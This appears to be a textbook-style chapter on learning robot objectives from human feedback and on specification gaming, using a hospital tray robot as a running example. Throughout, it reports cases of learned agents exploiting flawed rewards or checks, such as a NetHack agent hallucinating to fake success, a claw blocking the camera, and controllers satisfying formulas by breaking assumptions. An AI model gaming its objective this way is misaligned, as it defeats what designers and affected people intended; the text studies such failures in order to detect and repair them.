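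Every method recovered the direction of the blade because the possible trajectories included many blade orientations, so even random pairs often differed in orientation. Trajectories that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer in the small workspace. The stove result is also less striking on the real arm than in the scores, because the software measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge and still score fairly well.

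In two other simulated scenes, with one or two neglected features, the edited beliefs led to rewards that scored 13% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11% higher after ten.

Twelve people then answered questions about a robot that carries a mug of coffee. Editing the beliefs and telling people which feature the robot was unsure about each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. The explanation also lowered the average workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, the researchers told the participants all four objectives in advance and gave the software the correct list of neglected features.

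Naming the feature left one participant unsure how much weight to give it compared with everything else. An answer about the cat alone can't show how much closer to the stove the arm may move to avoid the cat. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

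### Learning a formula from yes and no

A user can also judge runs one at a time, as acceptable or not. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses these judgments to find a formula in LTL for finite runs, which the user never has to read.

1. The user labels a few runs to start with, ten in the main experiments.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
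3. It picks a rival formula and looks for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
4. The user labels the run. The program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label, which always includes either the hypothesis or the rival.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no different rival is left.

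In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them, and the user wants each pickup to lead to a delivery before the next pickup. At one point the program has to choose between these two formulas:

$$\Box(\text{pickup} \Rightarrow \Diamond\bigcirc\text{deliver}) \qquad\qquad \Box\big(\text{pickup} \Rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg\text{pickup}\ U\ \text{deliver})\big)$$

The first formula requires only that some delivery follows each pickup. The program shows the user a run with two pickups and then one delivery, which the first formula accepts and the second rejects. The user rejects the run, which rules out the first formula. The program found the right formula after 20 labels.

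Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated user. When the program compared all rivals, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs of the experiment. It needed 16.2 labels on average when it could show any sequence of events, and 12.5 in simulated environments such as an office or a taxi route, where it could show only possible ones. Both averages include the ten initial labels. For the unrestricted sequences, the numbers grew with the size of the target, which counts its basic statements and connectives:

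| Size of target | Formulas generated (average) | Labels (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 55,800 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 3.9 million | 20.9 |

The largest search generated 5.1 million formulas. About twenty labels can be enough to choose among them, because 23 answers that each ruled out half the candidates would leave only one, and many of the candidates are equivalent.

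Randomly chosen runs reveal much less. A faster version of the program, which compares the hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping, ended with a wrong formula 135 times in the simulated environments. Sixty random test runs exposed only three of those errors.

Computing time limits the method more than the user's patience does. Without its numbers, the tray formula has size 5, and adding "always go slowly near a bed" raises that to 10. One search that allowed formulas only up to size 9 generated 31.4 million candidates, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The designer also has to supply the basic statements, such as "near a bed", and any thresholds in them.

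The user can speed up the search with hints in ordinary language. The program asks, for example, whether something required is missing, and if so, what. In the delivery example, the user's answer that a delivery should follow a pickup reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16. When the program searched only the formulas that fit the hint, correct hints about the type of fault reduced the number of labels by 10% for unrestricted sequences and 16% in the environments, but incorrect hints reduced the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%. Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, but correct hints then saved hardly any labels.

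The simulated user never made a mistake, but one wrong label would permanently delete the correct formula. A nurse who mislabels one run in 20 would get 16 labels right in a row only 44% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model handles errors better because it includes a probability of error.

A formula that is right in one environment may also be wrong in another. In the taxi environment, the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so no label can distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver".

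### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

People who compare two clips may not be adding up rewards. Suppose the tray robot is 45 seconds from the ward. In one ten-second clip it drives towards the ward, and in another it drives away from it. Under the tray reward from the first section, the robot loses half a point a second in both clips, so each has a sum of −5. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but almost everyone would prefer the first.

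Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{sum of rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V* is the highest return that the robot can still earn from a state. At the start of both clips, *V* is 100 − 22.5 = 77.5.

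| Clip | Sum of rewards | Time left at the end | *V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the ward | −5 | 35 seconds | 82.5 | 0 |
| Away from the ward | −5 | 55 seconds | 72.5 | 10 |

With the difference in regret in place of the difference in return, the same formula predicts that practically everyone will choose the first clip.

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had learned the rules and payoffs of a simulated delivery game. The summed-reward model gave these choices a geometric mean probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fits better, but guessing would give 50%, so neither model predicts individual choices well. With 180 or more comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal policies. With 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often, even though the researchers had collected some of the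 data specifically to help the summed-reward model.

*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know, or can estimate, how good each action is. A nurse who doesn't know that the east lift is faster can't tell that the robot made a mistake by taking the other one. *SP3O* proposes a model between the two that requires people to know less.

Showing complete runs avoids much of the problem. If two complete runs start in the same state and chance plays no part, both models make the same prediction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs partly for this reason, but notes that this makes it harder to tell which part of a run people liked.

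When chance affects the result, the designer has to decide whether people should judge the outcome or the decision. A robot that cuts through a crowd without touching anyone has made a bad decision but had a good outcome. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of the question matters, with nine people in each group. Compared with asking which path people preferred, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards paths with higher summed reward. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect in the same game.

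They also taught people to calculate regret. The training worked in the game it used but did not carry over to a new one, apparently because it was tiring. The untrained group's choices in the new game were already closer to regret than to summed reward.

### What the clips never showed

Under either model, people can judge only what they see. For example, the force of a robot's hand on a patient's arm doesn't show in a video. The learned reward is also unreliable for behaviour that didn't appear in any clip.

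People usually compare clips from recent runs of a policy that is still in training. The algorithm updates the reward based on their comparisons, and the policy trains on the new reward before the next round. Researchers then normally measure how well that policy performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) added a harder test by freezing the finished reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

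In one experiment, a simulated running robot learned from 2,000 comparisons. The longer the first policy trained between rounds, the better it ran, but the worse new policies did when trained from scratch on the learned reward. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained policy supplies too many clips of good running, so the reward contains little information about how a new policy, which starts by stumbling, can learn to run.

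In a second experiment, an agent earned points for staying in one of two rooms. The first policy soon learned to stay in that room, so few clips showed the other room, and the neural network sometimes assigned high rewards to places in it. Some of the new policies headed for those places and earned almost nothing under the true objective. When the researchers averaged five separately trained reward networks, the false rewards shrank, and every new policy did at least as well as the first.

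The tasks were simple, the answers were simulated, and longer training did no such damage in a small grid world. Still, a hospital that keeps using the first policy might never find out that its reward is faulty. The fault would appear when the hospital buys a different robot and trains it on the old reward. The test therefore matters most to a designer who wants a reusable record of what the nurse wanted.

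### Comparisons or demonstrations?

Comparisons take less physical effort than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared the 12 people in their coffee study with 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Excluding physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

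A comparison gives at most one bit of information. A demonstration usually gives more because it shows a choice at every step. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) measured how well policies performed after learning from different kinds of simulated feedback. In the table, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. A rating is a score for one run, and a stop is the moment when a supervisor interrupts the robot.

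| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The algorithm received 64 comparisons and one demonstration on the grids, and 256 comparisons and 32 demonstrations for the spacecraft. Each demonstration was therefore much more informative than each comparison on two of the three tasks. Comparisons did better on the grid with a trap, perhaps because a single good path shows little about the places it avoids. Using all four types gave the algorithm more data, which accounts for part of the gain in the last column.

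The demonstrations came from a simulated expert, which gave them an advantage. When they were noisier than the algorithm assumed, the combined method kept only 38–50% of its performance on two of the grids. Similar faults in any one of the other feedback types reduced its performance by at most 10%. Comparisons are the safer choice for an operator who drives the robot badly, or who would dislike a robot that drives the way they do.

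They can also be physically safer, since nobody has to demonstrate spilling soup on a patient to teach the robot that it is wrong. But someone still has to see a bad run to reject it, and performing arbitrary runs on a real robot is dangerous. A safety filter could block the worst runs, but then people could not reject them. Merker and colleagues cite work showing that rewards calibrated only on acceptable behaviour assign too high a value to unacceptable behaviour, so they showed every pair of runs in simulation. For the tray robot, that would require a simulator in which soup can spill.

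## What does a learned controller do with an objective that is nearly right?

A training algorithm keeps raising the return even after the controller behaves as the designer intended. If the objective is slightly wrong, the last few points may come from behaviour that nobody wanted. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, means scoring well on the written objective through behaviour that defeats its purpose, as P25's agent did by drinking forever. This requires no bad intent, despite the name, because the training algorithm has only the score and no information about what the score is for.

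### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

*J* is the expected return. The proxy is unhackable if raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

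In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at one point. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy score means at least one more of the two listed rooms is clean, and leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel that gain. If the designer lists only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

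Even the better proxy fails if the robot can behave randomly:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times out of ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same return.

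The reason is that a policy's expected return is the sum of its average visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, as in the procedure by Abel and colleagues. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and policies with the same return lie on a flat surface. If the proxy's surfaces are tilted even slightly relative to those of the true objective, moving in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Randomized policies fill the space between the deterministic ones, so there are always two policies that differ by a small step in that direction. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because they still fill a small region of the space.

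This is a very strict standard. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, since training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive, and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and state how bad a result must be to count as hacking. The resulting definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also uses, starts from a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if its own best policy does worse than the reference:

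$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A hospital could use its current robot as the reference and ask whether training on the new reward would leave the ward worse off than it is now.

### Cutting through a crowd

The tray robot loses half a point for each second of travel and five points for each second it spends within a metre of a person. Both kinds of penalty are common. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) describes rewards for arriving and penalties for taking too long or coming uncomfortably close to people.

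Suppose again that a group is crossing the corridor. The robot can wait *W* seconds for them or drive through, passing half a metre from one person. At its normal speed of 0.9 metres a second, it is within a metre of that person for 1.7 metres of its path, or about 1.9 seconds. Driving through is the better choice if

$$5 \times 1.9 < 0.5 \times W, \qquad W > 19$$

So the best policy waits for a quick group and cuts through a slow one. In choosing weights of 5 and 0.5, the designer decided, probably without asking a nurse, that one second of crowding a person is as bad as ten seconds of waiting.

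Now suppose the robot can double its speed as it passes. It then spends only one second close to the person, and the penalty is halved. For a group that takes 15 seconds to cross, the returns are:

| What the robot does | Length of trip | Time within a metre | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 105 seconds | 0 | 47.5 |
| Drives through at normal speed | 90 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 45.4 |
| Drives through at double speed | 89 seconds | 1.0 second | 50.7 |

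A nurse would rank these in the order shown, with the fast pass last. The slower robot waits, as the nurse would like, but the faster one rushes past, as it does whenever the wait would be longer than about nine seconds.

Raising the penalty moves this point but doesn't remove it. To make the fast robot wait a full minute, the designer would need a penalty of about 32 points a second. The robot would then lose 64 points if a visitor walked beside it for two seconds. That is more than the 55 it earns for a clean trip, so it might learn to avoid any corridor with people in it.

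*HEIGHT* (2024), which trains robots to move through crowds, describes the coefficients in its reward as the priorities of the subtasks. But the reward adds the terms together, so saving enough time can outweigh a penalty on a higher-priority subtask.

A published reward has similar gaps. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a robot 10 points for reaching its goal and −20 for a collision, and deducts 0.025 for each step. For each step within 25 centimetres of a person, it also deducts ten times the shortfall in metres. At 15 centimetres the robot loses 1 point per step for closeness, as much as it would lose by waiting 40 steps. At 26 centimetres it loses nothing for closeness. Unless the risk of a collision is high, the best policy under this reward will drive through any gap just wide enough to avoid the closeness penalty.

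The same reward gives the robot 4 points for each metre of progress towards its goal and deducts them if it moves back, except on steps within 25 centimetres of a person. The robot can therefore move away from its goal while 24 centimetres from a person without losing points, then earn more by moving forward while 26 centimetres from them. In principle, it could collect points by circling someone who stands still, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point. A trained robot may never learn to do this, especially if the people around it keep moving.

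### Why better training can make the outcome worse

In the corridor example, the faster robot behaved worse because it had more ways to raise its return. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did an early systematic study of this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained neural networks of different sizes on them, and measured each policy by the true reward.

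| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |
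| Epidemic rules | Weight on health too small | No |
| Epidemic rules | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game (Riverraid) | Weight on smooth movement too small | No |
| Video game (Riverraid) | Added penalty for shooting | No |

In one traffic task, the controller drives cars merging onto a busy highway. The goal is to shorten everyone's journey time, but the proxy reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars could not continue their journeys.

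The insulin case shows that whether a proxy is faulty can depend on whose intent counts. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, and larger networks reduced that risk further by giving more insulin. For a patient who has to pay, Pan and colleagues used expected cost as the true objective. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. By their estimate, the larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved, though a patient with good insurance might still want it.

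In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the trained policies that hacked the reward. A designer therefore can't conclude that a proxy is safe just because the two scores rise and fall together across some test runs. The precision of the controller's actions also mattered, not only the size of its network. When a traffic controller could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

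Pan and colleagues deliberately built in the faults, so five failures out of nine doesn't indicate how often real rewards fail. More capable agents also sometimes did better. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score.

Later theory helps explain why the true reward often rises at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that this rise and later fall is common, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a geometric explanation that uses the same space of visit counts. The space has edges because some things can't improve further. For example, the tray robot can't take a route shorter than the shortest one. Early in training, nearly everything that raises the proxy also helps the nurse, such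 as leaving the loading point and finding the ward. Once the robot reaches an edge, it can gain more points only by moving along it, which may lower the true reward. The tray robot saves the last few seconds by driving fast past beds and people.

Stopping early might avoid the fall in true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping point for designers who can bound how far the proxy and true rewards differ, but notes that stopping may also mean giving up some true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the flaws of any one.

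A reward learned from examples or comparisons may also be meaningless in situations that the data hardly covered, and strong training can lead the controller into them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this problem in language models. The problem resembles the false rewards that McKinney and colleagues found in a room that appeared in few clips.

A more recent case suggests that a reward can still be flawed after years of use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The software recorded a success in 40% of attempts, far more often than for earlier agents. But the agent usually stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. When a monster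 looked like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, many of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. They distinguish between a flawed score, which rewards the wrong thing, and a flawed environment, which allows something the designer thought impossible. Five of the cases involve physical or simulated machines:

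| Machine | Objective | What happened | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot claw | Look to human judges as if it is holding an object | The claw moved between the camera and the object | Score |
| Two simulated robots, with a third program that changes the resistance of a joint | For the third program, a large gap between the two robots' scores | The program made the task easy for one robot and hard for the other | Score |
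| Hide-and-seek players | Find the other team, or stay hidden | Seekers "surfed" on boxes, and hiders pushed ramps through a wall | Environment |
| Simulated humanoid | Move forward in many different ways | It fell over and slid along on its hips | Environment |
| Electronic circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm | Produce a steady signal at 25 kHz | The circuit picked up radio waves from nearby computers | Environment |

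The claw learned from people's comparisons of video clips, so the case is a physical example of the limits of such judgments. They saw the scene from only one angle, so they could not tell how far the claw was from the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

The box surfing came from an error in the rules of motion. Players could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could move itself and the box together. The objective, finding the hiders, was reasonable.

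The humanoid's designers had removed a common safeguard that ends a run when the robot's torso drops too low. They wanted to find a way of walking for every possible amount of foot contact, and had assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground.

The distinction is not sharp, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. In an early version of hide-and-seek with no outer boundary, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever. The researchers added walls around the playing area, which changed the environment, and a penalty for leaving it, which changed the score. The radio could also count as an example of a flawed score, because the test examined only two milliseconds of the signal, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer test might have revealed that the circuit was not producing a steady signal of its own.

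The difference matters to a hospital because the two kinds of flaw tend to appear at different times. A trick that relies on faulty simulated physics will usually fail on a real robot, perhaps dangerously, while one that exploits a flawed score can work just as well in the real world. The tray robot would still save time by rushing past people, and a care robot that had learned the scratching policy might press too hard on a real patient.

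The accounts are anecdotes chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. But the behaviour can persist after several repairs, since the hide-and-seek players found new faults after the researchers had fixed the old ones.

### A dogfight without safety rules

Sometimes a simulation leaves out a rule that people follow in real life. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Falco, a controller developed by Heron Systems, won all five simulated rounds against an experienced F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger. To score damage, an aircraft had to keep its opponent inside an imaginary cone, one degree wide and 3,000 feet long.

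Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent and fired head-on. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. In training, US pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. The simulation included neither limit, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said both aircraft "were violating routinely".

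Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the purpose of the contest. The training limits would not apply in real combat, so a controller meant only to win could reasonably ignore them. But the separation rule is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Banger also argued that the training rules build habits that the AI could exploit, such as avoiding positions that risk a collision.

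The published accounts establish that the rules were missing and that both sides broke them. They don't give Falco's reward function, so we can't tell whether a particular term encouraged the close passes. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by the team that built the simulator, warns that reward shaping often encourages behaviour against the spirit of the game, but it doesn't apply this warning to Falco specifically. A bad reward can't be the whole explanation, since the human pilot broke the limits too.

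The simulation did include a minimum altitude, and in earlier trials Heron's agents went below it in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron focused on the problem before the final. When Banger took the last fight down to the minimum altitude, Falco did not go below it. This suggests that Heron could also have trained Falco to keep its distance, although nobody tested that.

DARPA's follow-on programme flew AI controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and they reportedly kept to human safety norms. But the real aircraft differed from the 2020 simulation in many ways, and it carried safety pilots. Crediting the better behaviour to a better reward would therefore require evidence about how the team trained the controllers and which limits it imposed from outside.

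### Satisfying a formula by breaking its assumptions

A temporal logic formula assigns no weights to its requirements, so a controller can't accept a close pass to save a few seconds. But a formula can be satisfied in a way that defeats its purpose. Few machines can meet their goals in every environment, so designers usually write "if the environment behaves as assumed, meet the goals", or *A* ⇒ *G*. This formula is also true whenever *A* is false, even if the goals are not met.

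*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard or by injuring one of the team's own players.

Suppose the tray robot shares a narrow passage with a cleaning robot. The tray robot has to keep travelling between the kitchen and the ward, and the cleaner between a store and a bathroom. The designer can't control the cleaner but assumes that it keeps doing its rounds, which means that it will always clear the passage eventually:

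$$(\Box\Diamond\,\text{store} \wedge \Box\Diamond\,\text{bathroom}) \Rightarrow (\Box\Diamond\,\text{kitchen} \wedge \Box\Diamond\,\text{ward})$$

| What the tray robot does | Cleaner keeps doing its rounds | Deliveries continue | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes turns with the cleaner | Yes | Yes | True |
| Stays in the kitchen forever, leaving the passage free | Yes | No | False |
| Parks in the passage forever | No | No | True |

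The robot can satisfy the formula by blocking the passage as well as by taking turns. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, saw this happen when they gave a synthesis program called slugs a six-cell maze in which a robot and a moving obstacle each had two corners to keep visiting. If the obstacle set off towards the upper part of the maze, the robot moved into one of the obstacle's corners and stayed there. If the obstacle didn't move at once, the robot parked in the middle. In both cases the obstacle could no longer keep visiting both its corners, so the robot satisfied the formula without having to keep visiting its own.

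Slugs computes a controller rather than training one, but reinforcement learning would create the same incentive. If the reward equals the probability that the formula is true, parking in the passage earns the maximum reward and is simpler to learn than taking turns.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Make the controller respect its prohibitions for as long as the environment does.** The standard method for GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that computers can handle efficiently, already works this way. It prevents a controller from breaking a rule such as "answer every request at the next step" in the hope that an assumption will fail later. But Bloem and colleagues show that it doesn't help with "answer every request eventually", because no single moment ever breaks that rule. The passage example has the same weakness.
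- **Check that the environment can meet the assumptions whatever the controller does.** If it can, no controller can cheat in this way. This test is too strict for the passage, where the tray robot is able to block the cleaner but doesn't have to.
- **Rank the four possible outcomes.** The standard method treats every outcome as equally good except a missed goal when the assumptions hold. Bloem and colleagues suggest a cooperative ranking. The best outcome is that both the assumptions and the goals hold, followed by the goals alone, then the assumptions alone, and finally neither. Parking in the passage then comes last.
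- **Always leave the environment a way to meet its assumptions.** Majumdar and colleagues require that after any sequence of moves, the obstacle can still go on to complete its rounds. With this condition, their program found the solution in which the two take turns.

The last repair fits the passage best. It still lets the controller rely on the cleaner, and computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as for the usual method. But the designer can't simply add the condition to the LTL formula because, like the earlier requirement that a robot should "always be able to return to the start", it concerns possible futures and not just what happens in one run. The condition also guarantees only that the cleaner can do its rounds, so a tray robot could satisfy it and still be a nuisance.

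An assumption can also fail without the controller causing it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) points out that the controller may then do anything. In the paper's example, a program shares a data connection between two users, on the assumption that nobody ever locks the connection. When somebody did lock it, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. The paper shows that the designer can keep every rule by assuming only that the connection always becomes available again eventually.

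For the tray robot, the designer could similarly replace "the lift always works" with "the lift always comes back into service". A weakened assumption still needs checking. Another repair for the data connection assumes that nobody locks it while a user has access. Under a plain *A* ⇒ *G*, the program itself could make that assumption false by granting access during a lock.

### When the unexpected solution is better

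Surprising behavior can be useful, and people use learning algorithms partly to find solutions that experts would not. Dharna and colleagues include the example of move 37 in a 2016 Go match, which broke a long-standing convention and helped the program AlphaGo win. Go has an exact rule for winning, so nobody could argue that AlphaGo had scored well without playing well. A hospital delivery has no such rule, so someone has to decide whether a new way of doing it is acceptable.

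A fusion experiment published in 2022 shows how difficult that can be. Researchers trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. The physicists who ran the reactor had doubted it would work, and were amazed when it kept the plasma stable for two seconds. But it did this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because it might break the machine. The researchers took those coils away from the controller and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

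The objective did not include the strain, presumably because no engineer who knew the reactor would have used the coils that way. Because the score was excellent, only people who knew the reactor could see the problem. Expertise can also lead people to accept a controller's unexpected behavior. After losing to Falco, Banger said that in combat against a single enemy, he or she would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot that training rules forbid.

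## How can a wrong objective be caught before and during use?

The physicists who ran the fusion reactor had to notice the strain on it themselves, because the controller's score was excellent. When a controller exploits a faulty reward, its return goes up, so the return can't be used to detect the exploitation, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, points out. To catch the fault, the designer has to check the objective against information independent of it.

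### Comparing two rankings

The comparison can take place before any training. One of the eight sanity checks for driving rewards asks whether the returns rank two runs as people would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend this to a whole set of runs with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the runs, the designer calculates the return of each, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

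$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

In the next tray robot example, a group of people needs 15 seconds to cross the corridor. The table gives a nurse's ranking of four runs and each run's return under the original reward and with the penalty for closeness doubled.

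| Run | Nurse's rank | Return, penalty of 5 | Return, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the group | 1 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Drives through at normal speed | 2 | 45.4 | 35.8 |
| Drives through at double speed | 3 | 50.7 | 45.9 |
| Never sets out (two minutes) | 4 | −60 | −60 |

Four runs make six pairs. The original reward ranks four of them as the nurse does but wrongly puts the fast run above the first two, so the score is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. With the higher penalty, only one pair is still in the wrong order and the score rises to 0.67. No closeness penalty, however large, can correct that last pair, because the faster robot always spends less time near the person, so the designer has to add a term for speed near people.

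The score doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. Muslimani and colleagues return to Knox's car reward, which ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above one that stays parked. They rank these two options alongside a successful trip and a certain crash, which makes six pairs to compare. Most people would prefer the parked car but would order the other five pairs as the reward does, so the score is again 0.67. The reward's one error is to rank risking a crash above staying parked, so a designer should look at which pairs are ordered differently as well as the score.

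Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if all the runs start in the same state and the final potentials are zero, so a reward isn't penalized for including it. The choice of runs matters much more. If every run passes the beds at the same speed, the ranking contains no information about speed near the beds. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs with clearly different behavior, and got theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty task, they scored 54 rewards with small sets of runs and again with 1,200. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 when the small set contained 12 runs, and at 0.93 when it contained 25.

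### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues repeatedly asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants could always consult an expert's ranking of 12 runs and watch the clips. Each participant worked under all three conditions in the table.

| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (scale of 1–7) | Average time |
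|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| The rewards and their scores | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| The rewards, their scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they leave out the time an expert needs to rank the runs. The task's true score served as the "expert", so the ranking contained no mistakes or forgotten wishes. The choices should also have been easy, because in 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse one avoided hunger on fewer than two steps in 200. Without the score, people still picked the worse reward about a third of the time, which shows that a designer can learn little from looking at the numbers.

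Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All 11 saw 15 pairs of runs, the expert's preference in each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the score. Controllers trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

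The groups were very small. One perfect reward and four useless ones would give an average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points, so moving one person to the other group could have changed the result considerably. The apparent benefit of a single number is still interesting because the other group had all the information needed to count the disagreements.

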